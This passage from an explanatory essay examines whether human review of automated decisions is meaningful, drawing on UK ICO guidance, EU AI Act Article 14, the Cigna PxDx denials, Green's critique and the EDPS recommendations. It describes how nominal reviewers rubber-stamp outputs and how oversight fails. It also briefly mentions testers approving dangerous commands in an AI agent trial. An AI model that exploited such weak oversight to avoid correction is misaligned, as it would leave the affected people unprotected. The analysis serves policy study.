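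An employer in this position can either have someone properly consider every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. With 1,000 applicants and three minutes for each, the first option takes 50 hours. The second usually takes much less time, but it protects only the candidates who object.

The ICO's guidance also does not count a system as making a decision if it only applies a simple standing rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. But a lettings platform that judges prospective tenants from their payment history and ratings from past landlords makes a decision about each of them. So a landlord who sets the rule "no unreliable tenants" leaves most of the decision to the software, because it has to judge who is unreliable, whereas with "no lets under six months" it only applies what the landlord has decided.

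For the intelligence services, the same Act sets a much weaker test. A decision counts as "entirely automated" only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who has that opportunity but never uses it would apparently satisfy the test. The testers in Anthropic's trial would also count as being in control when they approved dangerous commands.

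The ICO's guidance is unsettled. According to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), it will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. In November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on the subject as forthcoming. Ministers can also make regulations that define which cases have meaningful human involvement. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO has separately asked companies for evidence about AI agents, including how they log their actions and who is legally responsible for the data they use.

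### What the EU AI Act asks of designers

Data protection law examines how an organisation took a decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead regulates the design of the tool. Companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used for hiring, education, credit and policing, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to the task must be able to:

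- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second check for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate.

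Article 14 covers much of what user control requires, including seeing, correcting and stopping. But it mostly concerns what overseers can do, rather than what they do. A hiring tool could meet the design requirements even if its user rejects every candidate marked red without reading their application. The requirement that people remain aware of automation bias is also modest, because someone can know about the bias and still have only four seconds to review each case.

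As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

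Some tools will be exempt from the duty for longer. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a supplier that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without additional obligations. The exemption ends if the supplier significantly changes the design. A company with a hiring tool that is hard to oversee therefore has a reason to release it before December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

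### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute over nominal human review comes from the United States, where the rules are different. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong. It described PxDx, a program the health insurer Cigna used to compare the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments it accepts for that diagnosis. When they did not match, a company doctor signed the denial, often in a batch with others. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

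At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At the 33 seconds that volunteers needed with Hossain and colleagues' best approval screen, they would have taken 2,750 hours. The 1.2 seconds is an average over batches, so it doesn't show how long any doctor spent on a particular claim, but it leaves almost no time to open a patient's file.

Cigna replied that the reporting mischaracterised a simple tool for paying doctors faster. It said that PxDx sorts claims by matching codes and does not use AI, that most of the claims it covers are paid automatically, and that nobody is refused care because the review happens after treatment. This answers some of the criticism, since paying straightforward claims immediately is useful and doesn't require a doctor. But Cigna's reply doesn't explain what the doctor's signature added to a denial. Patients may also have to pay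 for treatment they have already had, and ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of them to appeal.

Cigna's strongest argument would be that its doctors used their judgement earlier, when they decided which tests suit which diagnoses. PxDx would then be applying their rule, and reading each file would add little. This is plausible for a test that never helps patients with a given diagnosis. But if the test helps some patients with that diagnosis, the codes may not show whether a particular patient is one of them.

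In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California, alleging that it had used the program to avoid the individual medical review it owed them (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). On 31 March 2025, the judge dismissed part of the case but let other claims proceed, including one that Cigna had breached its duties to members of employers' health plans. A judge assumes the allegations are true at that stage, so the judge did not decide whether the doctors had really reviewed the claims.

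The European rules would treat the same facts differently. Article 14 would not apply if Cigna is right that PxDx isn't AI, but the doctors' role would still matter because data protection law covers automated processing of any kind. A doctor who signs a batch without opening the files would fail the ICO's draft test, and the UK's stricter limits would apply because the decisions use health data.

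### Does requiring oversight excuse bad tools?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green found that the research mostly shows they can't. The rules therefore reassure the public without protecting it. Officials can adopt a tool that would otherwise look too unreliable or controversial, because a person will have the final say.

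Several cases described by the EDPS fit this argument. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers could change the result, but heavy workloads and little training made this hard, and some managers discouraged or forbade it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated demands to repay welfare benefits, but performance targets made this hard by rewarding them for issuing as many demands as possible.

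People who are free to overrule a tool may still not correct the mistakes that matter most to those affected. The EDPS reports experiments by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

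Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify that use and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case, and a democratically accountable body would have to approve it.

One objection is that imperfect review still helps some people. A job centre adviser who corrects one case in fifty has helped that person, and dropping the review requirement would leave nobody to make the correction. Green would answer that the comparison should include not using the tool at all. Another objection is that the law has become harder to satisfy with just a signature. The ICO could challenge employers about their red candidates because the law requires involvement to be meaningful. But its inquiry also supports Green, since most of those employers sincerely believed that their managers were in charge.

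### Blaming the nearest person

A reviewer who can't prevent a mistake may still get the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but *Moral Crumple Zones* argues that the moral kind protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little training for.

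In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone and that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

The driver and Uber can both be at fault. Critics of Elish could point out that the driver was not doing her one job. If nobody blamed operators for that, they would have less reason to stay alert. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, and punishing her did not make it easier for the next driver. Elish's argument is strongest when an investigation looks no further than the operator.

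Data protection law partly avoids this problem because it puts the duty on the organisation. The Dutch authority fined Uber rather than a manager who should have reviewed the drivers' accounts, and the patients in California sued Cigna rather than its doctors. But the ICO recommends recording who reviewed each decision as proof of real involvement, and an organisation can still use that record to identify which staff to discipline.

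### What the Supervisor recommends

The EDPS accepts much of both arguments. It warns that using people as the final safeguard "risks legitimizing defective and controversial systems", and that overseers should not become scapegoats. If someone misses an alert, investigators should ask why the system produced so many alerts and whether the instructions were adequate. The EDPS also thinks no amount of oversight can make some tools acceptable, and it would reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright.

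The EDPS nevertheless considers oversight worthwhile if organisations provide the conditions that Sterz and colleagues describe, and it holds employers and suppliers responsible for much of this. Reviewers need enough time, training that includes examples of the system's failures, and assurance that they won't be penalised for overruling it. Where people rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to treat the tool as if it were making the decisions itself.

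Its suggestions for review include hiding the system's answer until reviewers have given their own, and having two people assess a case separately so that the second doesn't simply follow the first. Reviewing a sample of cases costs less than reviewing all of them, but a mistake may cause harm before anyone notices it, and people outside the sample get no review. For the same reason, the ICO does not accept spot checks as meaningful involvement, though a sample can show whether a system treats some groups worse than others.

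These measures are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. Much of the EDPS's case consists of examples of failure, which show what goes wrong more clearly than what would have prevented it. Its strictest proposals would also take up much of the time automation was supposed to save. The EDPS says regulators and companies urgently need standard ways to measure whether oversight detects and corrects errors.

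Airport security already tests whether screeners notice threats. Software inserts pictures of weapons and other threats into the X-ray images of real bags at unpredictable times, then shows screeners whether they found them. The airport learns how often its screeners miss something, which a record of approved bags would not show. Neither Article 14 nor the UK Act requires an employer or an insurer to run such a test.
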